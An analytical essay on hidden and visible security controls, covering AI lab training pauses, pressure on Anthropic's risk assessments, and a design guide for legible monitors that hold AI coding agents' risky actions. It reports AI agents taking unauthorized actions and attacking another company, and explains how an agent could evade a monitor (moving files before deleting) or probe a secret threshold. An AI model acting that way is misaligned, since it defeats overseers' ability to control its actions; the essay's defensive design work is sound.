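OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. This second halt therefore lasted at most 11 days. The company announced the resumption on October 23, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had used its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the new setup, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had just reported several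 new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Wallstreetcn.

Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's frontier models no longer get internet access during training. The restriction is permanent, but researchers can plan around it more easily than around a pause that might return without warning.

### What the pause cost

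OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The cost is hard to estimate from the length of the halts, because some teams resumed work quickly while others were still waiting in mid-August, and OpenAI could have used the idle processors for something else.

The company estimated that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. At 20%, a queue of research jobs that used to take ten days would take twelve if monitoring and research shared the same fixed supply of processors.

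Monitoring can therefore slow research even when nobody waits for a review. A researcher in that queue would see only that processors were scarce, and might blame a colleague's large experiment. OpenAI has not said whether its monitors and its research share processors, but it has published an estimate that staff can compare with the length of their queues and with the harm that the monitoring prevents. Anthropic has published nothing similar about its bandwidth caps.

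### Pressure on Anthropic's risk judgements

Karnofsky documents internal pressure at Anthropic over judgements about risk rather than slow transfers. Under the company's safety policy, a judgement that a model had become dangerous could halt development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and linked them to levels of protection. People at Anthropic generally understood the higher thresholds to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic thought its models might reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, perhaps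 for years, or slowing it almost as much.

Staff who assessed the models therefore knew that an unwelcome answer could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Such pressure could change a judgement without anyone lying. Suppose that a needless declaration of danger and a missed danger would each do 100 units of damage. Someone who wants to minimise the expected damage should declare a threshold crossed if the probability that it has been crossed is above 50%. Now suppose that a declaration triggers a long pause, so that a needless one does 900 units of damage. The break-even point rises to 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%. An assessor who puts the probability at 70% would declare the threshold crossed in the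 first case and stay silent in the second. Outsiders who took that silence to mean the threshold had probably not been crossed would think the model safer than the assessor did.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes the same point about the policy's incentives and adds that these incentives could lead to a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky's testimony is valuable because he advised on these decisions from inside the company. But he is also an interested party, since he had argued for a new policy for about a year and led the work on it, and the pressure he describes is one of his main arguments for the change.

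He sees some value in commitments. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for certain weapons work, which required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He also noticed that when colleagues wanted to loosen a safeguard, someone often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report. This discouraged careless changes without ruling out sensible ones. He objects to burdensome measures that reduce risk only a little. Staff may follow the letter of such rules while ignoring their purpose, or come to dislike safety work in general.

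### The 2026 revision and its critics

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do. The company sets out its own goals in a published roadmap and describes the danger from its models in regular risk reports. It no longer implies that it will pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall short. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the main parts of the policy.

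Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Another wrote that people had relied on it when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes and had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But he conceded in the post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

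The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed he had been right all along that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was empty. In a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had said so in advance.

A critic quoted in thezvi's second post on the policy raised a more serious objection, about the pressure itself. The critic argued that if Anthropic could not trust itself to measure abilities that might trigger a pause, its attempt to govern itself had failed. thezvi added that the attempt had at least failed gracefully, since Anthropic had noticed the problem.

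The revision reduces the consequences of declaring danger, so the break-even point in the calculation above moves back toward 50% and assessors can be more candid. But it does this by removing Anthropic's commitment to stop after such a declaration. Karnofsky hopes that public goals, embarrassment and performance reviews will still motivate people, but admits that this is an open question.

Outside assessors would have less to lose from an unwelcome finding than Anthropic's own staff. The new policy requires external review only for models with extreme abilities, although Anthropic said it would try to start earlier. Karnofsky thought the requirement should ideally apply somewhat sooner, and said the threshold was high partly because of a lack of time. This seems the weakest part of the revision, because it leaves Anthropic's staff to judge the risk for now.

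Karnofsky also predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's old one. Less than six months later, OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its own safety policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This counts only somewhat against the prediction, because OpenAI's halts lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky feared that Anthropic's old policy could require a pause of years. OpenAI had also just seen its own agents attack another company, so it had much clearer evidence of danger than Anthropic's assessors had when they felt the pressure to declare their models safe.

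## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight controls below range from a firewall rule to a cap on how fast data can leave Anthropic. Where nobody recorded what users suspected, the third column gives a likely guess.

| Control | What affected people saw | Actual or likely suspect | How the cause came to light | What happened to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls that discard "too big" messages | Uploads and pages that hang | The remote server | Pings of several sizes, recordings of traffic | Widely kept; newer software works around it |
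| CPU limits on containers | Slow, erratic programs with low processor use | Hardware, the kernel or security fixes | Counts of throttled periods | Kept, loosened or removed, depending on the company |
| STIBP, on by default in Linux | Some programs at half speed or less | The Intel processor | Tests of successive kernel versions | Narrowed, mainly to programs that ask for it |
| Hospital security changes after a breach | Possibly longer waits for an ECG | Hackers | A comparison of hospitals, which left the cause uncertain | Unknown |
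| Microsoft Defender's scanning | Slow computers while Firefox ran | Firefox | A recording of which functions used the processor | Kept, but it uses much less processor time |
| OpenAI's rerouting to an older model | Slower, weaker help with code | Busy servers | The model's name in a log | Kept, with notices added |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits | Possibly weaker answers | An ordinary mistake by the model | Anthropic's system card | Made visible |
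| Anthropic's caps on outbound data | Possibly slow transfers | The recipient's equipment | Anthropic's own report | Kept; Anthropic expects to tighten them |

Five of these controls demonstrably slowed or weakened someone's work. The evidence on hospitals is disputed. Nobody has publicly identified an answer weakened by the Fable 5 limits or a transfer delayed by the caps.

Once people knew what a control did, they seldom removed it everywhere. More often they narrowed it, reduced how much it slowed or weakened the system, or added a notice. The clearest examples of removal involved CPU limits, though many companies kept them.

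### Three patterns and their exceptions

When a control reacts to an amount, such as packet size or volume of data, a small test can pass while a large job fails. An ordinary ping gets through where full-sized packets are silently dropped, and a 50 GB transfer can finish within an allowance that a 500 GB transfer exceeds. OpenAI's rerouting reacted to the subject of requests and then applied to whole accounts, so one trivial request from an affected account was enough to reveal it. To find a control that reacts to content, a tester has to vary the subject of the requests rather than their size.

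Averages over time can hide short pauses. A program that the kernel pauses for most of a tenth of a second can look 80% idle when its activity is averaged over a minute. Averages across users can also hide effects concentrated in a few organisations. A limit on 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic could have weakened almost a third of the answers at a few organisations.

STIBP is an exception to this pattern because it slowed the affected programs for as long as they ran, so the slowdown showed up in their average speed. The hospital researchers depended on averages even more, because no single hospital could have detected the effect. An average is misleading mainly when it mixes affected people or periods with unaffected ones.

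The people affected by a control often don't run it. Hotel guests can't inspect the hotel's firewall, and Firefox's developers couldn't read Defender's source code. But Twitter set the CPU limits that slowed its own services, and its engineers still had to search for the cause.

Knowing about the harm doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed either. Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues, in *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction* (2023), interviewed 14 security managers and consultants with an average of 20 years' experience. The interviewees knew that security measures often reduced productivity and could name the causes, but they couldn't do much about it because their organisations put compliance with outside standards first. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, and managers who agree to discuss friction may be unusually aware of it.

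People usually suspect whatever they were using when the trouble started. In the disputes over Claude's quality, many users instead suspected a deliberate throttle. Someone who has been caught out by one hidden control may start to suspect one whenever a system performs badly.

### Accident, neglect and design

People who discover a silent control often assume that someone hid it on purpose. That is only one of three possibilities.

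Silence is accidental when the people who set up the control didn't know it would slow or weaken the system. An administrator who blocks ICMP may not know that the rule makes uploads hang.

Neglect means the operator knows or could easily find out that the control affects people, but hasn't told them. Linux developers turned on STIBP without publishing how much it slowed systems. OpenAI began rerouting requests before most versions of Codex could display a notice.

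A control is silent by design when its designers decide that the people it affects should not know about it. Anthropic made that decision for Fable 5. A firewall that drops a scanner's packets without replying is also silent by design, but its silence is easier to defend because the person who isn't told is often an attacker.

A firewall can be designed to hide its blocking from attackers and accidentally hide it from the company's own staff too. An accident can also become neglect once the problem is well known. Blocking all ICMP can cause path MTU black holes, and engineers have been warning about them for more than 25 years, so an administrator who blocks all ICMP today has less of an excuse than one who did it in 1995.

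Press coverage can blur these differences. Fortune's (2026) story on the Fable 5 reversal mentioned earlier complaints that Anthropic had degraded Claude Code by "quietly rolling out changes". But only the Fable 5 limits were deliberately secret. One of the Claude Code changes came with a notice, and another caused problems because of a bug.

An operator's own account is weak evidence of whether it left a control undisclosed deliberately or through neglect, because a company caught hiding a control has an incentive to call it an oversight. Documents from before the complaints are better evidence. Anthropic's system card stated at launch that users would not see the limits, but no comparable document exists for STIBP.

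### Why workers disable machine guards

Factories provide some of the best evidence on whether people disable controls that get in their way. Many machines have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A small metal key on the door fits into the switch, so a worker who leaves a spare key in the switch can run the machine with the door open.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) summarises a study by German accident insurers, which estimated that workers had defeated 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The researchers did this by averaging estimates from 940 people connected with metalworking companies, rather than by counting devices. These people had returned a short questionnaire, given out mainly at training centres. About 65% of them were inspectors or safety specialists,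 according to the full report, now published by the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower figure, just under a third.

A press release on the DGUV website changed the claim from a share of guards to a share of machines, "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". If every machine had three guards and workers defeated 37% of guards at random, about 75% of machines (1 − 0.63<sup>3</sup>) would have at least one defeated guard. The two figures would match only if workers always defeated either all of a machine's guards or none. The release also applied an estimate for metalworking to all industry.

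Inspectors also documented 202 actual cases, which are better evidence about motives. About a quarter of the operators said defeating the guard made the work faster or more productive. In more than 9% of cases, the job required it. Defeating the guard took 12 minutes on average, and the company tolerated it in almost 60% of cases. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added danger at 2.5 and inspectors rated it at 4.2. The researchers acknowledged that inspectors were more likely to find a jammed switch than a change to a machine's software.

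The insurers responded partly by trying to remove the reasons for tampering. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes an app that identifies incentives to defeat a guard, and gives examples of guards that don't obstruct the operator.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey. Between 2020 and 2022, 839 people, mostly safety professionals, estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines. The figure was 40% for wood and metal companies. The drop from 37% to 27% isn't evidence of progress, because the new survey covered machines instead of devices and included more industries. Its respondents also came through trade fairs, journals and social media, which probably attracted people who already cared about the problem. Still, 57% of them thought defeating had become less common over the previous decade.

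The survey supports the idea that workers defeat safeguards more often when the safeguards hinder their work. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards. Only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam and generally hinder the work less.

Managers' attitudes seem to matter too. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected where superiors tolerated tampering and 23% where they did not. The same people reported both the tampering and the tolerance, though, and someone who notices more tampering may also notice more managers who tolerate it.

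### The compliance budget

Office workers make similar choices about security rules. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply. The paper concludes that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and to the company, and that security managers should treat willingness to comply as a limited budget.

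Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day, and logins already take eight. A new five-minute check would exceed that limit, even if it were reasonable on its own. The employee may skip the check, or do it and skip something more important. Real limits are not this exact, and 17 interviews can't measure them.

Two of the three researchers took part in a larger follow-up, *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), which drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and 1,256 survey responses. Half of the employees interviewed reported sharing passwords so that colleagues without the right permissions could get into a system. More than half had carried sensitive files on unencrypted personal USB drives, some because the company's encrypted drives were too small.

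One survey question described a team with a deadline, restricted files and a week's wait for access. The most popular answer, chosen by 33%, was to email the restricted archive to the whole group. The same respondents rated this the second-riskiest option, so more training about the risk might not have changed their minds. The interviewees were promised no reprisals, which makes their admissions more credible. The survey is weaker evidence because it asked what people would do in an imagined situation.

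Kirlappos and colleagues also found that managers often went along with the workarounds. They mention another company that threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules, though enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its staff every month.

*Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (Parker, 2026) describes Goel, Malik and Sinha's survey of nearly 300 US employees. Employees were most likely to feel exhausted by security requirements when these interfered with their main work. Those who felt confident about handling security tasks were more likely to keep complying even when they were tired of them.

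All of these studies concern controls that people knew about. An employee can't decide to skip a rule whose only sign is a slow network, and employees who blame the network for a delay may remain just as willing to comply. But employees who suspect a hidden control may blame the security team even for slow transfers it didn't cause. None of the studies tested either possibility.

### Visible controls that go and silent ones that stay

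The machine guards are strong evidence that making a control visible doesn't keep people from disabling it. The operators knew exactly what was stopping the machine, which made the guards easy to defeat. Administrators can see which Spectre protections Linux is using and turn them all off with one option. Buffer removed its CPU limits once it knew about the throttling.

Some silent controls have lasted because nobody noticed them. Examples include firewall rules that block "too big" messages and the CPU limits that one team kept for over two years until a consultant linked them to an outage.

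Silence may therefore help an operator keep a control in place for a while. But people can't support a control they haven't noticed, and whoever discovers it may react as AI researchers did to Fable 5. Until then, nobody reports its false positives either.

### How far eight cases can support a general claim

The eight cases can't show how often silent controls cause trouble or how often people remove them, because the table includes only controls whose effects someone traced or whose operators described them in public. Suppose companies run 100 silent controls, people discover ten, and complaints lead to changes in five. Half of the known controls would have changed, but only 5% of the total.

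Outright stops are much easier to notice than a bandwidth cap that adds 45 minutes to a transfer, which would be unlikely to make the news. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, covered OpenAI's pause while it was still under way. Two weeks later, Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported a halt at Anthropic.

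Even a random sample of eight would be too small to show how common a pattern is. If five of the eight fitted a pattern, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, at 95% confidence. These eight cases are also not independent, since two concern the Linux kernel and three come from just two AI companies. The table has no matching group of visible controls, so it can't show whether a notice makes a control last longer.

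A few cases are enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. The CPU limits show that throttling can occur even when processor use is low, and the guard studies show that people don't always leave a control alone once they can see it. To learn whether notices help overall, a company could apply the same cap to all its staff, show a notice to a random half, and compare how many people in each half complain, find a workaround or ask for an exemption.

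## How to make an oversight measure visible and defensible

A company whose staff use AI coding agents could have a second model check every action and hold the risky ones until a person approves them. OpenAI gives similar advice to businesses whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It recommends denying unauthorised actions, pausing ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, keeping logs, and blocking actions when nobody can review them. OpenAI's own monitor reads sessions after they end, so it can only detect harm that has already happened. Holding an action can prevent that harm, but it also makes people wait.

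Suppose a company's agents take 40,000 actions a day, and a monitor holds 0.5% of them for an average of six minutes each. That makes 200 holds and 20 hours of delay a day. Whether 20 hours is too much depends on what the monitor prevents. To judge that, the company needs a legible monitor, meaning that the people it affects and the people who decide whether to keep or change it can see what it does, why, and how much delay it causes.

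### Marking every hold

The first feature to build is a record for each job of when any hold began and ended, which rule caused it and what the reviewer decided. Suppose an agent usually updates a software library in 50 minutes but took 95 today, and the record shows three holds totaling 18 minutes. The engineer can then look elsewhere for the cause of the other 27 minutes of delay. Without the record, the engineer might blame the monitor for all 45 minutes or never consider it.

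The same subtraction works for the whole company. If agents' jobs run 150 hours a day over their expected time, the monitor accounts for 20 of those hours, or about 13%. A manager who wants to remove the monitor to speed up the agents can see that 130 hours of daily delay would remain.

The subtraction is approximate. An agent that works on something else during a hold loses less time than recorded, while a job that misses a nightly release because of a six-minute hold loses a day. The average can also mislead. If 180 holds take two minutes each and 20 take 42 minutes, the average is six minutes, but most of the complaints will come from the people who waited 42. The company should therefore publish the longest waits too.

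The company can also use the record to compare the delay with what the reviews prevent. If reviewers reject four of the 200 actions, that works out to five hours of waiting per rejection. That is a short wait if the agents were about to delete four shared databases, but a long one if they had only misnamed four files.

### Reason codes

Web servers already have a standard way to tell a program that a limit has stopped it. A server that receives too many requests can reply with status code 429. The standard, which hjjae2 reproduces in *RFC 6585 Additional HTTP Status Codes*, recommends that the reply explain the limit and allows a "Retry-After" header with the time to wait. In the standard's example, a site allows each user 50 requests an hour and sets the header to 3,600 seconds.

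http.dev's *Retry-After* explains that the same header can accompany code 503, which means that the server is overloaded or down for maintenance. A program can therefore tell whether it exceeded its own limit or the server is in trouble. IETF's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2022), a draft standard, adds headers that show how much of its quota a program has left, so that it can slow down before it reaches the limit.

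A notice from the coding monitor might read, "Held for review: deletion outside the project folder. Usual wait: six minutes. To appeal, contact the review desk." The monitor needs separate codes for a shortage of reviewers and for its own breakdowns. If a crash leaves nobody able to review actions, the monitor should block them all, but without a separate code, engineers would blame the rule about deletions.

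These web standards show that reason codes are practical on a huge scale, but they aren't evidence that people tolerate a limit better when they know the reason.

### Explaining a refusal

A code is too short to explain a decision that depends on several rules. Google employees use internal tools through BeyondCorp, a system that lets them work from any network but checks the user and the device. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system served about 12 million "access denied" pages a day, and that an experienced engineer could need several minutes to find the cause of one. At one minute each, finding the cause of every denial would take 200,000 hours of work a day.

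A button Google added to the page opens an explanation portal. The portal repeats the request, checks each system's rules until it finds the one that failed, and translates the result into plain language. If the employee isn't in the right group, the portal identifies the group and links to a page for requesting membership.

BeyondCorp had one problem that resembled a gray failure. If an engineer at home tried to open a printer's settings page, BeyondCorp's browser extension would send the request to Google's proxy server, which could not reach the printer. The extension raised no alert because all the company's tools still worked. Google solved this with an error page that appeared only for private network addresses and told users how to switch the extension to a direct connection.

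Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) report in *Migrating to BeyondCorp* that the project's share of all technical support issues fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and that the project caused 30% fewer issues than similar IT changes at Google. These numbers are encouraging, but they come from the team that ran the project. The team also improved its training, documentation and rollout methods, so the numbers don't show how much the explanations helped.

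Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive* notes that the explanation engine also helped the company troubleshoot BeyondCorp during the rollout. A similar page for held actions could include a button marked "this is routine work". If 30 engineers press it for the same rule in a week, the security team knows to check that rule first for false positives.

### Trial runs that log without blocking

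Until the monitor has run on real work, the 0.5% is only a guess. SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts which files and network ports each program can use, has a "permissive" mode for this situation, which allows everything but logs whatever it would have denied. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that an administrator can make a single program permissive and keep the restrictions on the others.

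Google did much the same before it moved staff to a more restricted network. According to Peck and colleagues, a simulator on employees' computers logged the traffic that the new network would block, while the computers stayed on the old one. Google then moved the computers whose traffic already complied, and within a year more than half of its computers had switched. But employees could keep adopting incompatible software during the trial, so Google eventually made the new network the default.

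A two-week trial of the coding monitor might show that it would hold 2% of actions. That is 800 holds a day, or 80 hours of waiting at six minutes each. Engineers could then fix the worst rule before anyone had to wait. The trial would not measure actual waits, which would probably be longer than six minutes because reviewers would have four times as many holds to handle. It would also give no protection, so the company should still hold the most dangerous actions while the trial runs.

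The monitor should avoid SELinux's "dontaudit" rules, which deny access without logging the denial. Standard SELinux policies include these rules because programs often ask for more access than they need, and logging every harmless refusal would fill the logs. Red Hat concedes that the rules make troubleshooting harder.

An administrator can turn these rules off with the command "semodule -DB" and repeat the failed task. If the logs still don't explain the failure, *Troubleshooting Problems Related to SELinux* (McCabe, Walker and Boy) recommends switching to permissive mode and trying again. If the task still fails, SELinux is not the cause. Administrators can't use the kernel's status files for Spectre to rule out a cause in this way.

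The coding monitor could skip repeat notices to engineers about the same rule, but it should still log every hold. It could also let an engineer rerun a job in log-only mode on a disposable copy of the project, where a bad deletion does no damage.

### Short, announced outages

Some agents may bypass the monitor, like the custom and local setups that OpenAI's monitor missed. Suddenly blocking them all might break an overnight job that everyone had forgotten.

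GitHub announces short outages, called "brownouts", before it removes something permanently. In April 2026, it announced that it would disable SHA-1, an outdated cryptographic algorithm, for 18 hours on July 14 and remove it from its web connections on September 15 (GitHub, 2026). It also planned brownouts on July 16 and 23 before closing GitHub Models, a service for using AI models, on July 30 (GitHub, 2026).

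An earlier case shows that a brownout can change the operator's plans. GitHub (2022) scheduled outages of 12 and 24 hours for some old addresses that programs used to manage teams, and planned to remove the addresses on March 15. Requests during the outages would return an error, giving the programs' owners a clear failure to investigate. Three days after the first outage, GitHub announced in *Paused* (2022) that measurements and feedback had changed its understanding of the impact, and it postponed the removal by months.

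The company with the coding monitor could block unmonitored agents for four hours on an announced day and see which teams call. It should also search its logs, because the block will miss rare jobs. A job that runs briefly once a month, at a random time, has less than a 2% chance of falling within even a 12-hour outage.

### Comparison groups

Marking holds doesn't reveal every drawback of a control. Engineers may stop giving agents the tasks that tend to trigger the monitor, and the monitor also uses processors. A company can find these drawbacks by comparing work done with and without the control.

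Google did this with Site Isolation, a Spectre defence that keeps pages from different websites in separate processes in Chrome. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) explains that the company turned it on for 99% of desktop users and left it off for 1% to monitor and improve performance. Google also told the public that Site Isolation increased Chrome's memory use by about 10% to 13%. Four months later, Linux turned on STIBP by default without giving users any such figure.

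A 1% group is large enough for Chrome but may be far too small for one company. Suppose each coding task takes 20 actions, so the company has 2,000 tasks a day, and the monitor adds an average of 0.6 minutes to each. If task length varies by about 30 minutes around the average, then by the same standard as the earlier calculations, detecting that delay would take about 39 days with half the tasks in each group and about 2.7 years with only 1% of tasks exempt from holds.

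The direct record of holds is therefore the better measure of waiting time. Comparing a group of tasks with holds to a group without them is worthwhile only if the company suspects that holds cause larger problems the record doesn't show. The company should still review the tasks in the group without holds after they finish.

### Exemptions that end

Suppose a nightly clean-up job causes 60 of the 200 daily holds, and reviewers approve all 60. Exempting that command in that folder would save six hours of waiting a day, but exemptions tend to stay in place once granted.

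Peck and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Google opened temporary gaps in its new network only for services with a concrete plan to comply. Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues reported in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (2023) that exceptions had lasted much longer than expected, and that it was often hard to find one executive responsible for them. Management support had waned after the first successes, and Google had shut down the analysis that identified which work needed an exception. The exempt groups ranged from dozens to thousands of people, and the BeyondCorp team understood their needs less and less.

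A plan to comply was evidently not enough. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that exceptions should at least expire and require renewal, and that each should have a support team. They also conclude that a company with the necessary logs can end unused exceptions automatically.

Google already had an automatic process of this kind for its VPN, an older way for staff to connect from outside. If an employee went 45 days without using any service that required the VPN, Google sent an email warning that access would end in 30 days, then a reminder a week before the end (Escobedo et al.). An employee who needed the VPN could keep access by using it for such a service.

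In later migrations, Google let employees opt out temporarily without approval, but they had to describe their work and, if possible, name an expert or support team. Their answers led Google to incompatible tools it hadn't known about.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a similar rule for the browser's experimental settings. *Chromium Flag Ownership*, by ellyjones and avi, explains that every setting needs an owner, who receives a notice when it expires. A setting that never expires needs a written reason and approval. According to another version of the document, the project adopted the rule because many of its hundreds of settings were obsolete and often prevented developers from removing old code. Owners can easily postpone an expiry date, which is harmless for a browser setting but too lax for a gap in a safety control.

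The clean-up job's exemption should name an owner and end after, say, 90 days unless someone outside the owner's team renews it. The monitor should keep logging the exempt actions so that a reviewer can find out, although only afterward, if the job starts to delete something new.

### What attackers and agents should not see

Notices can help people evade a control, as Anthropic argued when it defended Fable 5's hidden limits. But telling people that a control acted, and how to appeal, doesn't require telling them exactly what triggers it.

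Google's BeyondCorp discloses a block without giving every user the full reason. Its proxy is open to the internet, so Google put the detailed explanations in a separate portal and varied them according to how much it trusted the user and device. The portal replaces sensitive details with vaguer ones. In extreme cases, it only tells the user to contact the support desk, where staff can verify the user's identity and look up the reason. OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error similarly discloses a block without revealing the threshold.

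For the coding monitor, the division might look like this:

| Who | What they see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer whose job is waiting | That the monitor acted, the general rule, the usual wait and how to appeal | Exact thresholds and detection methods |
| AI agent | That the action has not gone ahead | The rule and the reviewer's notes |
| Reviewers and security staff | The full record | Nothing |
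| Managers who decide the monitor's future | Daily holds, delays, rejections and exemptions | The contents of individual sessions |

A secret threshold offers little protection if someone can test it freely. Suppose the monitor holds uploads above a secret size between 0 and 1,000 MB. Someone who halves the range with each attempt can find the threshold to within about 1 MB in ten tries, whether or not the notice mentions size. Human reviewers help because every held attempt reaches one of them, and a series of oddly sized uploads looks suspicious. Notices are riskier where software alone handles the attempts and nobody looks at the pattern.

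The arrangement can fail if the agent reads the engineer's notices. An agent that learns of a rule against deletions outside the project folder could move the files into the folder and delete them there. This may just be the quickest way to finish the task, so the agent need not be plotting anything. If the company later trains a model on such sessions and rewards finished tasks, it may also teach the model to avoid the monitor.

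The company should therefore send notices through a channel that the agent can't read, and block its access to the monitor's logs. The agent may still find out about a hold, since it can infer one from a six-minute wait, and a helpful engineer may paste the notice into the conversation. Secrecy also keeps an agent that made an honest mistake from correcting it, because the agent doesn't know what was wrong. As a compromise, the reviewer could write a short instruction, such as "archive these files instead", without mentioning the rule.

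### When a wait is better than a refusal

A refusal is usually easier to understand than a delay, but a delay can be better during a temporary overload. Suppose reviewers can clear 30 holds an hour and a busy release produces 60 at once. If all 60 wait in a queue, the last one clears after two hours. If the monitor refuses half of them, 30 jobs stop, and engineers may resubmit them immediately and add to the load.

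Queues work only if the overload ends. If 40 holds keep arriving every hour and reviewers clear 30, 80 actions will be waiting after eight hours, and a new one will take two hours and 40 minutes to be reviewed. By then the monitor should refuse low-priority jobs and say when to retry, as a web server can with HTTP status code 503, or the company should add reviewers.

Slowing also makes sense when the delay itself gives protection, as with Anthropic's caps on outbound data, but not when a dangerous action will go ahead after the wait without a review. The affected person should see a notice explaining any delay.

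### Laws that make quiet removal harder

A company can drop even a well-designed monitor when a deadline approaches. A public commitment to keep the monitor makes this harder, because the company has to explain the removal to outsiders.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some commitments legally binding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

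The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

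Suppose a framework promises that people will review high-risk agent actions before they go ahead. A manager who wanted to drop that promise would have to justify the change publicly. If the company switched off the monitor but left the promise in place, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

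However, the law gives companies a lot of leeway. It does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. A company could promise only "appropriate monitoring" and then cut the share of actions it checks from 100% to 50% without changing the wording of that promise. Even a clearly material change can take effect up to 30 days before the public learns of it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

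The law also covers only part of what the monitor does. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the 200 daily holds would involve much smaller accidents, such as a deleted folder, so a company could remove the rules for those without changing its framework. The company can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. Its reports to the state on risks from internal use are confidential.

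Illinois adds an outside check through a law signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls for compliance. The auditor gets unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. California considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped them from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

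Like California's law, the Illinois act requires frameworks to address internal governance and risks from internal use, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises it. The audit is limited to compliance with the act's section on frameworks, in the text quoted by DLA Piper (2026), so an auditor could confirm that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework. The test is whether the company has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

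An auditor who comes once a year could also miss that a monitor was off for a month between visits, but the record of holds would help reveal it. If a monitor normally holds 200 actions a day, switching it off for 30 days would leave the record about 6,000 entries short, and the company would have to explain the gap to the auditor.
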